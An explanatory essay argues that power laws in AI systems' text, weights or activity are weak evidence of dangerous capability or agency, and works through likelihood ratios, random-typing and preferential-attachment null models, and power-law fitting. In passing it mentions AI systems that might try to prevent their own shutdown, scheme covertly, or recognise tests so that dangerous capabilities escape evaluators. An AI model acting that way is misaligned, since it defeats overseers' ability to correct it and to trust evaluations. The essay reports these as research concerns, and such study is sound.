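# Why power laws and similar statistical patterns are weak evidence of dangerous capability in AI

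## What a power law is and when a pattern is evidence

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For example, doubling the side of a square always multiplies its area by four, whatever the square's size. Researchers have reported power laws in the sizes of cities and earthquakes, in personal fortunes and in word frequencies. In artificial intelligence (AI), they have reported power laws in the text that language models write, in the models' numerical weights, in the way prediction errors shrink with training, and in the activity of interacting AI agents. Finding a power law usually reveals little about what a system can do, because many processes that lack intelligence, agency and danger also produce them. Some observers have nonetheless taken power laws as a sign of one of these properties.

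### Power laws, heavy tails and the log-normal

Most of the power laws at issue describe how common items of different sizes are. If p(x) is the relative frequency of items of size x, the law has the form

p(x) = C · x^(−alpha)

where C is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. Alpha is the exponent, and it sets how fast large items become rare. With alpha = 2, items twice as large are a quarter as common. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = log C − alpha · log x, which is the equation of a straight line. This is why a power law appears as a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes.

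City populations are the standard everyday example. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts them with human heights. The tallest man on record measured 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. New York had 8 million inhabitants in the 2000 census and the smallest American town in the Guinness Book had 52, a ratio of more than 150,000. Unlike heights, town sizes don't cluster around a typical value. For American cities of 40,000 people or more, Newman estimates an alpha of 2.30. The 40,000 minimum matters because few real distributions follow a power law over their whole range, and the straight line tends to start only above some size.

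A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are much more common than they would be under an exponential distribution. Suppose that half of a country's towns with more than 10,000 people have more than 20,000. Under a power law with alpha = 2, one in ten of these towns exceeds 100,000 people and one in a hundred exceeds a million. Under an exponential distribution, the share of towns above a given size halves with every additional 10,000 people, so about one in 500 exceeds 100,000 and practically none exceeds a million.

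Power laws have heavy tails, but so do other distributions. The most common alternative is the log-normal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a normal distribution. It tends to arise where many independent factors multiply together. A log-normal bends downwards when plotted on two logarithmic axes, but a wide one bends so gradually that a long stretch looks straight. Newman gives the example of the number of sightings of North American bird species, which spans more than five orders of magnitude and is probably log-normal. Because it is hard to judge by eye whether a nearly straight line is straight, telling the two distributions apart takes formal fitting and goodness-of-fit tests.

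### Ranks and sizes

Many studies use a different chart. They list the items from largest to smallest and plot each item's size against its rank. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, traces the practice for cities to the physicist Felix Auerbach, who noticed in 1913 that the population of a German city was roughly that of the largest city divided by its rank. Dresden ranked sixth and had about 1/6.22 of Berlin's population. The general form is

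size = A / rank^s

where A is a constant and s is the rank-frequency exponent. Zipf's law is the same finding for words, with frequency in place of population and s close to 1: the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often.

The two exponents carry the same information. An item's rank is simply the number of items at least as large as it is. Solving the formula for rank gives rank = (A / size)^(1/s), so the number of items of size x or more falls as x^(−1/s). The frequency p(x) is the rate at which that number drops as x grows, and taking the rate of change adds one to the exponent. Hence

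alpha = 1 + 1/s

and s = 1 gives alpha = 2. A steeper rank curve means a smaller alpha, because more of the total sits in the few largest items. Notation is a trap here. Altmann and several other authors write alpha for the rank exponent, so a published "alpha of 1" and a published "alpha of 2" can describe the same data.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, measured rank-frequency slopes in human and machine text, fitting the 2,000 most common words separately from the rest. One of their collections pairs 58,500 human answers with 26,900 ChatGPT answers to the same set of questions. For the common words, s was 1.02 in the human answers and 1.01 in ChatGPT's, or an alpha of 1.98 against 1.99. For the rarer words, the slopes were 1.70 and 1.79, which Huang and colleagues interpret as less varied use of rare words in the machine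 text. The rare-word slope was steeper for the machine text in all nine of their collections.

Human texts differ from one another by more than this. Across the nine collections, the common-word slope of human writing ranged from 0.87 to 1.07, with informal forums at the upper end. Nobody could reliably tell from the slope alone whether a person or a program wrote a text, let alone what else the author could do.

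### Evidence as a ratio

Frank (2009), writing about biology in *The Common Patterns of Nature*, gives the general principle that a pattern is strong evidence for a particular process if only that process can generate it. If many processes can generate the pattern, observing it only narrows the explanation to that broad set.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so an observation with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it looks.

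In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 AI systems have some capability of concern, so the prior probability for any one of them is 10%. A power law appears in 95% of the capable systems and 90% of the incapable ones, which is 95 capable and 810 incapable systems. The probability that a system with the pattern is capable is 95/905, or about 10.5%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and finding the power law raises the estimate by about half a percentage point.

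A direct test might be passed by 80% of capable systems and 5% of incapable ones, a likelihood ratio of 16. Among 100 capable and 900 incapable systems, 80 capable and 45 incapable ones would pass, so a system that passes has an 80/125, or 64%, probability of being capable. Capable systems pass this test less often than they show the power law, so the test is better evidence only because incapable systems seldom pass it.

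| Observation | Capable systems (of 100) | Incapable systems (of 900) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law present | 95 | 810 | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| Power law absent | 5 | 90 | 0.50 | 5.3% |
| Test passed | 80 | 45 | 16 | 64% |
| Test failed | 20 | 855 | 0.21 | 2.3% |

Evidence from such patterns accumulates slowly. It would take about 51 independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.06, to match a single pass on the test, and power laws found in the same system are rarely independent of each other.

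The absence of a power law can be stronger evidence than its presence. In the table, a missing power law halves the odds while its presence barely raises them, because nearly every system has one. Frank makes a similar point about nature, where a departure from the expected pattern suggests that some process worth finding has disturbed it. Newman mentions that family names follow a power law in the United States and Japan but appear to follow an exponential distribution in Korea. That exception calls for an explanation specific to Korea, whereas another power law would not. A faulty measurement can also remove a pattern, so each absence has to be interpreted case by case.

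### Null models

The argument depends mostly on the 90% in the example, and there are good reasons to expect the corresponding figure for real power laws to be high. Newman's review covers power laws in phone calls, moon craters, solar flares and wars, among other things, and reports the prevailing view that many different mechanisms produce them. Frank offers an explanation for why different mechanisms lead to the same pattern. When many small influences combine, most of their details cancel out, and the overall shape depends on the little information that remains. If only the mean and variance remain, the result is a normal curve. If only the mean remains, it is an exponential, and if only the geometric mean remains (the average taken on a logarithmic scale), it is a power law. Processes with nothing else in common can therefore produce the same curve, which makes a pattern of this kind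 a generic regularity.

Researchers use a null model to check whether a pattern is generic. They build a process that lacks the property in question and see whether the pattern appears anyway. The classic null model for word frequencies is random typing. In *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, Berman (2025) concludes from random typing that a Zipf-like curve in a language model's output is no sign of understanding.

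In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the inside of language models. They studied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. A second language model writes a short explanation of each component, and the explanation scores well if it helps to predict where the component is active. Heap and colleagues ran this procedure on trained models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings the scores were similar, especially for the larger models, although the random copies had learned nothing. High scores alone therefore don't prove that the autoencoder has recovered concepts the model learned.

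Comparing the trained models with the null model also led to a better measurement. Heap and colleagues counted how many different tokens (words or pieces of words) each component responded to. In the trained models, the range widened from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers handle more abstract features. In the random copies, most components responded to only one token or a few. This more specific measure revealed a real difference between the systems that the explanation scores had missed.

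A match with a null model does not show that the process behind a pattern is random. Frank warns that a random-looking pattern can come from a random process or from many non-random ones whose effects cancel in the total. A language model whose word frequencies match those of random typing is plainly not typing at random. The match shows only that word frequencies cannot settle which kind of process produced the text.

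### Dangerous capability and agency

The word "capable" in the worked examples stands for a specific hypothesis, but debates about AI risk tend to mix several hypotheses. A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause serious harm if used. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine kinds, including breaking into computer systems, deceiving people, helping to acquire weapons and planning over long periods. It distinguishes a model's ability to cause extreme harm from its propensity, meaning whether it tends to use its abilities that way.

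Agency is the property of choosing actions because of what they bring about, so that behaviour changes when the consequences change. This definition follows *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

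The smallest worked example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on a strip of three icy squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right, but it slips and ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Going right therefore finds the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and going left finds it with a probability of 30%. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will switch direction. That switch is the evidence of agency, because a record of the mouse running right, however long, would also fit a mechanical toy that only runs right.

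This is the main reason a power law is such poor evidence of agency in particular. It summarises what a system did under one set of conditions, but agency concerns what the system would do under others. Kenton and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier definition of agents, which is based only on actual behaviour and so can classify the rock as an agent.

Agency and dangerous capability can each occur without the other. The mouse has agency and no dangerous capability. A program that finds a way into a computer system when asked, and otherwise does nothing, has a dangerous capability but little or no agency, since the user supplies the aim. Propensity also varies separately. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that a system might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing the commands that would do it, or might know how and never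 try unless told to. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that measured tendencies such as risk aversion predicted differences in performance between systems with similar capabilities. Each hypothesis needs its own likelihood ratio, because a hacking test with a ratio of 16 for capability may have a ratio close to 1 for agency.

### Prediction and safety

A pattern can be useful for forecasting even if many different processes produce it. Altmann describes researchers using statistical laws to estimate the risk of extreme events, although the validity of many of these laws is still disputed. Newman shows that for a power law with exponent alpha, the largest of n observations grows on average roughly as n^(1/(alpha − 1)). If alpha is 3, the largest of a hundred times as many observations should be about ten times as large. An engineer can use this to plan for floods or network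 traffic without knowing what causes the pattern, if the fit is good and conditions stay much the same.

A power law is weak evidence of danger, but that does not make it evidence of safety. In the first worked example, the probability of a dangerous capability was 10% before anyone looked for the pattern, and it would still be 10% if the likelihood ratio were exactly 1. The reasons for concern behind that figure would still apply. Summerfield and colleagues criticise much of the research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. They say they do so because they take the risk seriously.

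A model can also fail a direct test and still have the capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Such a model would move from the table's "passed" row to its "failed" row while keeping the capability. The more often this happens, the weaker a failed test is as evidence that the capability is absent.

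## Word frequencies from random typing and from repetition

Zipf's law holds only roughly in human writing. In *Statistical Patterns in Written Language*, Zanette (2012) counted 363,128 words in *David Copperfield*, 14,078 of them different. The most common word, "the", occurs 13,763 times. If the law held exactly with an exponent of s = 1, the second most common word would occur about 6,900 times and the tenth about 1,400 times. Instead, the second, "I", occurs 13,472 times and the tenth, "my", 5,207 times. On a log-log plot of frequency against rank, the curve starts out shallow, follows a straight line from a rank of a few dozen to a few thousand, and then falls slightly faster.

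The slope also varies. Between ranks 50 and 1,000, Zanette found a slope of 0.67 for Virgil's *Aeneid* and slopes above 1, reaching 1.20, for *Don Quijote* and *David Copperfield*. Zanette attributes the difference to inflection, since Latin spreads each noun and verb over many forms that count as separate words. In a sample of many languages cited in Ferrer-i-Cancho's *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (2025), s ranges from 0.765 in Thai to 1.442 in Korean, with an average of 1.13. Only some texts pass strict tests of the straight line itself. *Large-scale analysis of Zipf's law in English texts* (2015) examined 31,075 books and other texts and found more than 40% of them compatible with one pure power-law form of Zipf's law.

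### Random typing

The philologist George Kingsley Zipf explained the pattern by economy of effort. Speakers would have the least work if one word meant everything, while listeners would prefer a separate word for every meaning. Zipf thought the compromise between them produced a few very common words and many rare ones. In 1965 the psychologist George Miller rejected this explanation with a thought experiment about monkeys typing at random. If the strings between spaces counted as words, their frequencies would follow the same curve, even though the monkeys weren't communicating with anyone. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had published the underlying result in the early 1950s.

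The derivation needs only a typist who hits the space bar with probability p and otherwise hits one of M letters, all equally likely. It has three steps:

- There are M^k possible words of k letters.
- The probability of any particular word of k letters is proportional to ((1 − p)/M)^k, because the typist has to hit k specific letters in a row.
- Shorter words are more probable, so they take the top ranks. A word of k letters comes after all the shorter ones, which puts its rank r at roughly M^k. Hence k is roughly ln r / ln M.

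Substituting this k into the probability gives a power law in the rank:

probability ∝ r^(−s), with s = 1 + ln(1/(1 − p)) / ln M

The 1 in the exponent s comes from the factor 1/M^k, because M^k is roughly the rank of a k-letter word, and the rest comes from the factor (1 − p)^k. For M = 26 and p = 0.2, s is 1 + 0.223/3.258, or about 1.07, which corresponds to an alpha of 1.94. Miller used p = 0.18, which is close to the share of spaces in English, and got an s of 1.06.

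Each additional letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and divides each word's probability by 26/0.8, or 32.5. The exponent of the power law is the logarithm of 32.5 divided by the logarithm of 26, which is again 1.07. A power law appears whenever the number of items grows exponentially while the size of each item shrinks exponentially, whatever the items are.

Equal letter probabilities are unrealistic, but the pattern does not require them. Perline and Perline (2015) proved in *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* that s approaches 1 as the alphabet grows, under very broad assumptions about how the letter probabilities differ.

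Word counts in a finite text follow the formula only roughly. Berman derives how often a random typist repeats a given word. In a million keystrokes with M = 26 and p = 0.2, each one-letter word appears about 1,230 times, each two-letter word about 38 times and each three-letter word about once. A particular four-letter word has less than a 4% chance of appearing. Plotted by rank, these counts form a staircase with one step per word length, and the power law describes only its overall slope. The steps are smoother when some letters are more likely than others.

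### Repetition and preferential attachment

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a different mechanism in 1955, building on a model that the statistician Udny Yule had devised for the number of species in a genus. In Simon's model, a text grows one word at a time. With probability *a*, the next word is new. Otherwise it repeats an earlier word, chosen with probability proportional to the number of times that word has already occurred.

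Suppose the text has t words so far and a particular word accounts for n of them. The chance that this word comes next is (1 − a)·n/t, so on average its count grows at the rate

dn/dt = (1 − a)·n/t

A word that first appeared at position t₀ has therefore grown to about n = (t/t₀)^(1−a). Turning this around, a word has reached a count of n or more only if it first appeared before position t·n^(−1/(1−a)). New words arrive at a constant rate, so the number of such words is proportional to n^(−1/(1−a)). Going from "n or more" to "exactly n" adds one to the exponent, as in the conversion between s and alpha:

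alpha = 1 + 1/(1 − a), and s = 1 − a

With a = 0.1, alpha is about 2.11 and s is 0.9. In a text of 100,000 words, a word that first appeared at position 100 would occur about 500 times, and one that first appeared at position 10,000 would occur about 8 times. The two words differ only in when they first appeared. Simon's equations also imply that about 53% of the different words occur only once.

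The mechanism also applies outside language. Zanette describes a model of surnames in which people die and each newborn usually takes an existing surname, with a probability proportional to how common it is. The model closely fits the surnames in telephone books from Argentina and Berlin.

Simon's model has clear faults as an account of writing. It assumes that new words arrive at a constant rate, but they become rarer as a text goes on. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length with an exponent below 1. Manin (2008), in *Zipf's Law and Avoidance of Excessive Synonymy*, found that the rate of new words in *War and Peace* fell roughly as the position in the text to the power −0.4. According to Zanette, a falling rate lets Simon's model produce values of s above 1, which the original version cannot do. Manin's more basic objection is that words in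 the model become common purely by luck, whereas most rare words are rare because people rarely need them.

Growing networks can follow the same rule. In the model that Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published in 1999, each new node links to a fixed number of existing nodes, and a node's chance of receiving a link is proportional to the number of links it already has, a rule called preferential attachment. Simon's formula gives the exponent if we count link ends instead of words. Every link has one end at the new node and one at an old node, so half of all ends go to new nodes and half go to old nodes in proportion to the links they already have. That makes a equal to 1/2, and alpha is 1 + 1/(1/2), or 3. A few nodes become hubs with very many links, although no node does anything to attract them.

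### Mandelbrot's optimisation argument and the dispute with Simon

Mandelbrot also derived Zipf's law from the assumption that language is efficient. Suppose that the word of rank r costs C_r to produce, and that C is the average cost per word. The average information per word is the entropy H, the sum of −p·ln p over all words, so a rare word carries more information each time it occurs than a common one does. Mandelbrot asked which word frequencies would make the cost per unit of information, C/H, as small as possible. The solution, as Manin presents it, is

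p_r = A·e^(−H·C_r/C)

where A is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Words become exponentially rarer as their cost rises. If the cost of a word is its length, and every string of letters is available as a word, the word of rank r has about ln r / ln M letters. The cost then grows with the logarithm of the rank. Putting a logarithm inside an exponential gives a power, so p_r falls as r^(−s) with s = H/(C·ln M).

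A random sequence of letters carries the most information per letter, so a writer who optimised in Mandelbrot's sense would produce text with the word frequencies of random typing. Mandelbrot called the optimisation and random-typing versions "fully equivalent mathematically" and said that they appeal to different intuitions. We therefore cannot tell from Zipf's law alone whether anyone optimised the text.

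Manin points out two difficulties with the optimisation account. The exponent is very sensitive to the exact form of the cost, and it is hard to see how speakers would reach the optimum. People say "table" when they want to mention a table, not because the word has a favourable ratio of information to cost.

Mandelbrot and Simon attacked each other's models in six papers between 1959 and 1961. A central question was whether the exponent s is above or below 1, because Simon's original model allows only values below 1 and random typing with equally likely letters allows only values above 1. Real languages have exponents on both sides of 1.

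| Source of the distribution | s | alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Random typing, 26 letters, p = 0.2 | 1.07 | 1.94 |
| Simon's model, a = 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.11 |
| Barabási–Albert network | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Thai | 0.77 | 2.31 |
| Average across languages | 1.13 | 1.88 |
| Korean | 1.44 | 1.69 |

Random typing and Simon's model both give exponents within the range found in human languages, so an exponent near 1 is not evidence for one of these mechanisms over the other, or over Mandelbrot's.

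### Objections to random typing

Random typing has attracted more criticism than Simon's model, much of it about word length. The derivation requires the number of different words to grow 26-fold with each additional letter. Manin counted the different words of each length in a Russian frequency dictionary and in *War and Peace*, and found that the number rises and then falls. Random typing also predicts the wrong word lengths in running text. With p = 0.2, one-letter words would be the most common, at 20% of all words. In *David Copperfield* they make up about 7%, and three-letter words are the most common at about 22%. Zanette shows that the result depends on word lengths, because Zipf's law would disappear if a random typist had to make all words equally long. Real texts must therefore get their Zipf-like curve in some other way.

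Zanette also objects that random typing makes the exponent depend on the size of the alphabet, which is not the case in real languages. This is less persuasive because the predicted effect is tiny. With p = 0.2, going from the 26 letters of English to the 21 of Latin raises s only from 1.068 to 1.073. A stronger objection is that the exponent for the *Aeneid* differs from that for the English novel by far more than this, and in the opposite direction.

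Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, tested directly whether random texts match real ones. They took ten English texts, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* at 27,342 words to *Ulysses* at 269,589, and generated random texts with the same number of words. In the simplest version, all characters including the space were equally likely. In the most realistic one, every character had the same probability as in the real text. They compared vocabulary size, the mean rank of the words and the spread of the ranks. The real texts differed from the random ones on every measure in every version. The smallest gap was 36.8 standard deviations, and a gap at least that large has a probability of less than 0.1% under any distribution. In most versions the random texts had far too many different words. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg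 did not search all possible settings, so some other choice of probabilities might still fit.

A third criticism concerns the claim, made by many authors, that random typing shows Zipf's law can arise without any optimisation. Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin (2019), in *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws*, showed that random typing is itself an optimal code. They consider codes in which every item has its own string of letters, and call such a code optimal if no other assignment of strings would make the average length shorter. An optimal code therefore gives the shortest strings to the most frequent items. Random typing with equally likely letters always does this, because shorter words are always more probable than longer ones.

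This defeats the claim that Zipf's law appears in the absence of an efficient code, but it does not show that efficiency requires an optimiser. *The optimality of word lengths* (2022) explains that the definition of random typing already links a word's length to its probability. Human languages are much further from the optimum than random typing is. Ferrer-i-Cancho cites an analysis of more than 1,000 languages in which the shortest possible code would, on average, reduce word length to only 30% of its actual value.

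The main point of the monkey argument still holds, because a random typist has nothing to communicate yet produces an approximate Zipf curve, whether or not the resulting code is efficient. Simon's model contains no letters, so objections about word length and coding do not apply to it. Ferrer-i-Cancho, who favours compression as the explanation for human language, accepts that a simple random process can easily produce Zipf's law and that nobody can infer the right model from the law alone. Ferrer-i-Cancho also notes that the law is not inevitable, because colour terms, kinship terms and some animal calls follow an exponential distribution.

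Meaningful text and noise both produce a roughly straight line with a slope near 1, so the line can't be used to tell them apart. Vocabulary size and word length separate English from random typing decisively, and they are just as easy to measure.

### Text from language models

A language model learns to predict the next token of human text, so one would expect its output to have similar word frequencies, but this depends heavily on a setting called temperature. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have about 99% and 1% at a temperature of 0.5, and 75% and 25% at a temperature of 2. Changing the temperature affects how the software samples from the model but not the model's weights, which contain everything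 it has learned.

Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts*, varied the temperature in eleven open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Granite 3.1 and Mixtral families. Each model wrote 40 to 50 texts of at least 24,000 tokens at every temperature from 0.4 up to 1.5 or 2.5, in steps of 0.1, starting from a single random token. The human texts used for comparison were long literary and philosophical works in five languages. In these works, the number of distinct words that occur at least n times fell as a power of n, with an average exponent of 0.98. The exponent for tokens was 1.01. Zipf's law with s = 1 gives an exponent of 1. The fitted line differed from the human data by 15.6% on average.

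Most models came close to this human level of fit only at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.2. The Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters fitted best between 1.3 and 1.5, but never as well as human text. At low temperatures, the texts soon degenerated and new tokens stopped appearing, so Heaps' law failed too. Mikhaylovskiy measured this by comparing how many new tokens appeared in each half of a text. On this measure, the Qwen and Granite models and the smallest Llama came closest to human writing at a temperature of 1, and the larger Llamas at about 2.

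Mikhaylovskiy found no significant relation between a model's size and the temperature at which it followed Zipf's law best. The largest Qwen model has about 65 times as many parameters as the smallest and is much more capable, yet both fit best in the same narrow temperature range. However, the smallest Llama model differs from the three larger ones, which resemble each other despite a 23-fold difference in size. Training the models to follow instructions raised the best temperature, especially for Qwen, and Mikhaylovskiy suspects that this shift grows with size. All eleven models date from 2023 or 2024, so the comparison does not cover the much stronger systems that followed.

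Even so, the pattern is a poor measure of capability. One model can follow Zipf's law or break it depending on the temperature, a number that the user sets, and models of very different ability follow it at the same temperature. The text doesn't have to be coherent either. The smaller models produced gibberish at higher temperatures, and Mikhaylovskiy could not statistically distinguish some of it from natural text. Using a long passage of *Tom Sawyer* as a prompt made little difference to which temperatures fitted best.

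The experiment also has limits. Mikhaylovskiy fitted straight lines to logarithmic plots after finding the maximum-likelihood estimates unstable, and switched off the additional sampling filters that most users leave on. Commercial chatbots at their usual settings can come very close to human slopes, as ChatGPT's answers did in the comparison with human ones. The same caution applies to the word-frequency exponent that researchers have reported for Moltbook, a social network of AI agents.

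### Tokens of text and sound

Berman proposes random text as the null model for token frequencies in language models. A mechanical procedure splits text into tokens, much as the space bar splits random letters into words. Berman argues that token counts would have a power-law tail even if the text were random, and recommends looking instead for departures from the random baseline, such as a limit on how often a letter repeats or word lengths that do not fall off exponentially. Researchers could also test whether a model can tell real language from random strings with the same frequency curve.

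Berman's derivation applies to tokens only by analogy, because it covers strings that end at a randomly placed space, whereas most tokenisers merge character sequences that are frequent in real text. Some evidence suggests that the exact rule for splitting text has little effect on the overall shape of the distribution. Mikhaylovskiy cites a test by the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who split a text at an arbitrary letter such as "e" instead of at spaces. The resulting pseudo-words still had a nearly Zipfian distribution, although the exponent dropped to 0.77.

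Zipf-like patterns also appear in tokens that do not represent text. A neural audio codec is a network that compresses recorded sound into a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, and a decoder can usually reconstruct the sound from that sequence. Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, ran 13 codecs on three speech collections of about ten hours each. Mimi had an alpha of 1.97 and SpeechTokenizer had 2.01, both very close to the value of 2 that is typical of words. Most of the others fell between 2.3 and 3, and one reached 4.48. These codecs encode what a person has already said and do not compose speech themselves.

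The exponents also depend on what the researchers count. Park and colleagues counted pairs of tokens for Mimi and sequences of three for SpeechTokenizer. When they counted single tokens for all 13 codecs, the average exponents for the three main types of codec were between 2.71 and 2.97 and did not differ significantly.

Park and colleagues then added noise as loud as the speech. White noise changed alpha by a median of 0.35, and recorded noise from places such as buses and restaurants by 0.23. Across the experiment, the noise condition accounted for about 28% of the variation in alpha and the type of codec for about 13%. The choice of speech collection accounted for less than 1%, although the collections differed in language and number of speakers. An earlier study of six codecs by the same group found that codecs with an alpha closer to 2 tended to reconstruct speech better, but the correlations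 were below 0.3.

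## Testing a claimed power law, with scale-free networks as the case

Mikhaylovskiy's exponents for language-model text are the slopes of straight lines fitted on logarithmic plots. This method goes back to Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late nineteenth century, and researchers in many fields still use it. It is easy to apply, but it often gives the wrong exponent and is a poor test of whether the data follow a power law.

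### Why a straight line misleads

Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, tested the method on data with a known exponent. They drew 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an alpha of 2.5, plotted how often each number occurred on two logarithmic axes, and fitted a line by least squares. Over 50 repetitions, the average estimate of alpha was 1.59. Grouping the numbers into bins of increasing width, a common remedy, gave 1.78.

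The error comes from the rare large values. On average, a sample of this kind contains the value 1 about 7,450 times, the value 10 about 24 times and the value 100 about 0.07 times. Actual counts are whole numbers, so most values around 100 do not occur and a few occur once. Zero has no logarithm, so the plot leaves out the values that do not occur. Those that occur once form a flat row far above the true line and make the fitted line shallower.

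Plotting the share of values above each size, or equivalently the rank-frequency curve, reduces this problem because each point combines many observations. However, neighbouring points share almost all their data, and the usual error formula treats them as independent. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) reports a similar experiment in which a line fitted to the rank-frequency plot gave an alpha of 2.570, with a stated error of 0.006. The true value was 2.5, so the estimate was off by about twelve times its stated error.

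Rank curves have a further weakness when the sizes are counts, such as word frequencies. The conversion alpha = 1 + 1/s is exact for continuous quantities, but for counts it holds only in the limit of large sizes. A perfect power law in the ranks is therefore not quite a power law in the sizes, and vice versa. Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2019), in *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law*, simulated data from both kinds of power law and fitted each dataset by size and by rank. Fitting the sizes recovered the exponents, sometimes with a small bias, but fitting the ranks was inadequate even when the ranks followed the power law.

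A line that looks straight on logarithmic axes is also poor evidence that the data follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on those axes. The usual measure of fit, r², which is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, does not help much because it is high for many other distributions as well as for true power laws.

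### The procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

Clauset and colleagues combined several existing techniques into one procedure. It estimates the exponent, finds where the power law begins, checks whether the fit is plausible and compares the power law with other distributions.

**The exponent.** Suppose for now that the power law starts at a known minimum, xmin. Above that point, its density is

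p(x) = ((alpha − 1) / xmin) · (x / xmin)^(−alpha)

The likelihood of a candidate alpha is the product of p(x) over the n observed values in the tail. Its logarithm is

n · ln(alpha − 1) − n · ln xmin − alpha · Σ ln(x / xmin)

where Σ stands for the sum over the n values. The best estimate is the alpha at which this expression peaks. Setting its rate of change to zero gives n / (alpha − 1) = Σ ln(x / xmin), and therefore

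alpha = 1 + n / Σ ln(x / xmin)

The standard error of the estimated exponent alpha is about (alpha − 1) / √n, so halving it takes four times as many observations. In an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, the maximum-likelihood estimate averaged 2.500. Whole-number data need their own version of the estimator. When Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous version to whole numbers starting at 1, they got an exponent of 4.46 instead of 2.5.

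**The minimum.** If xmin is too low, the fit includes data that do not follow the power law. If it is too high, the fit wastes good data. The procedure tries different values of xmin, estimates alpha for each, and measures how far the fitted curve is from the data. The measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

D = max |S(x) − P(x)|

where S(x) is the observed share of tail values up to x and P(x) is the share that the fitted power law predicts. A D of 0.05 means that the two never differ by more than five percentage points. The procedure keeps the xmin with the smallest D. In a deliberately difficult test, this worked well with about 1,000 or more observations in the tail.

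**The p-value.** The formula returns an alpha for any data, so the next step is to test whether D is small enough for a power law to be plausible. A computer generates many artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above xmin and resemble the real data below it, then fits each one from scratch and records its D. The p-value is the fraction of artificial data sets with a larger D than the real data. If 1,225 out of 2,500 have a larger D, p is 0.49, and the real data are about as close to a power law as a typical sample from one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.

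**The alternatives.** Even when the p-value is high, another distribution may fit just as well. The last step is to fit a log-normal, an exponential and other candidates to the same tail, and compute the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the power law and each alternative. A positive result favours the power law, and a negative result favours the alternative. Chance can push a small result either way, so a test devised by the economist Quang Vuong estimates how much the result would vary between samples. The test gives a second p-value, and the data favour one distribution over the other only if this value is below 0.1.

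One of the alternatives is a power law with a cut-off, x^(−alpha) · e^(−λx), whose extra factor makes the largest values rarer. With λ = 0 it is an ordinary power law, so it can never fit worse than one. For this pair, the test measures whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would produce.

### Ten values

A small example shows how much data these steps need. Take the values 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 2, 2.4, 3, 4.5, 7, 12 and 40, with xmin = 1. Their logarithms add up to 13.05, so

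alpha = 1 + 10 / 13.05 ≈ 1.77

with a standard error of 0.77 / √10, or 0.24. Two standard errors either way give a range from about 1.3 to 2.2, which covers every exponent for human languages, random typing and Simon's model in the previous section. The choice of xmin matters too. Starting at 2 leaves seven values and raises alpha to 1.94.

The fit looks good. The fitted law predicts that 41% of the values fall below 2, and 30% of the sample does. That is the largest gap, so D is 0.11. Goldstein and colleagues simulated samples from true power laws and found that D exceeded 0.18 in 10% of samples of ten values. Their table is for whole numbers, so it is only a rough guide here, but these ten values would pass comfortably.

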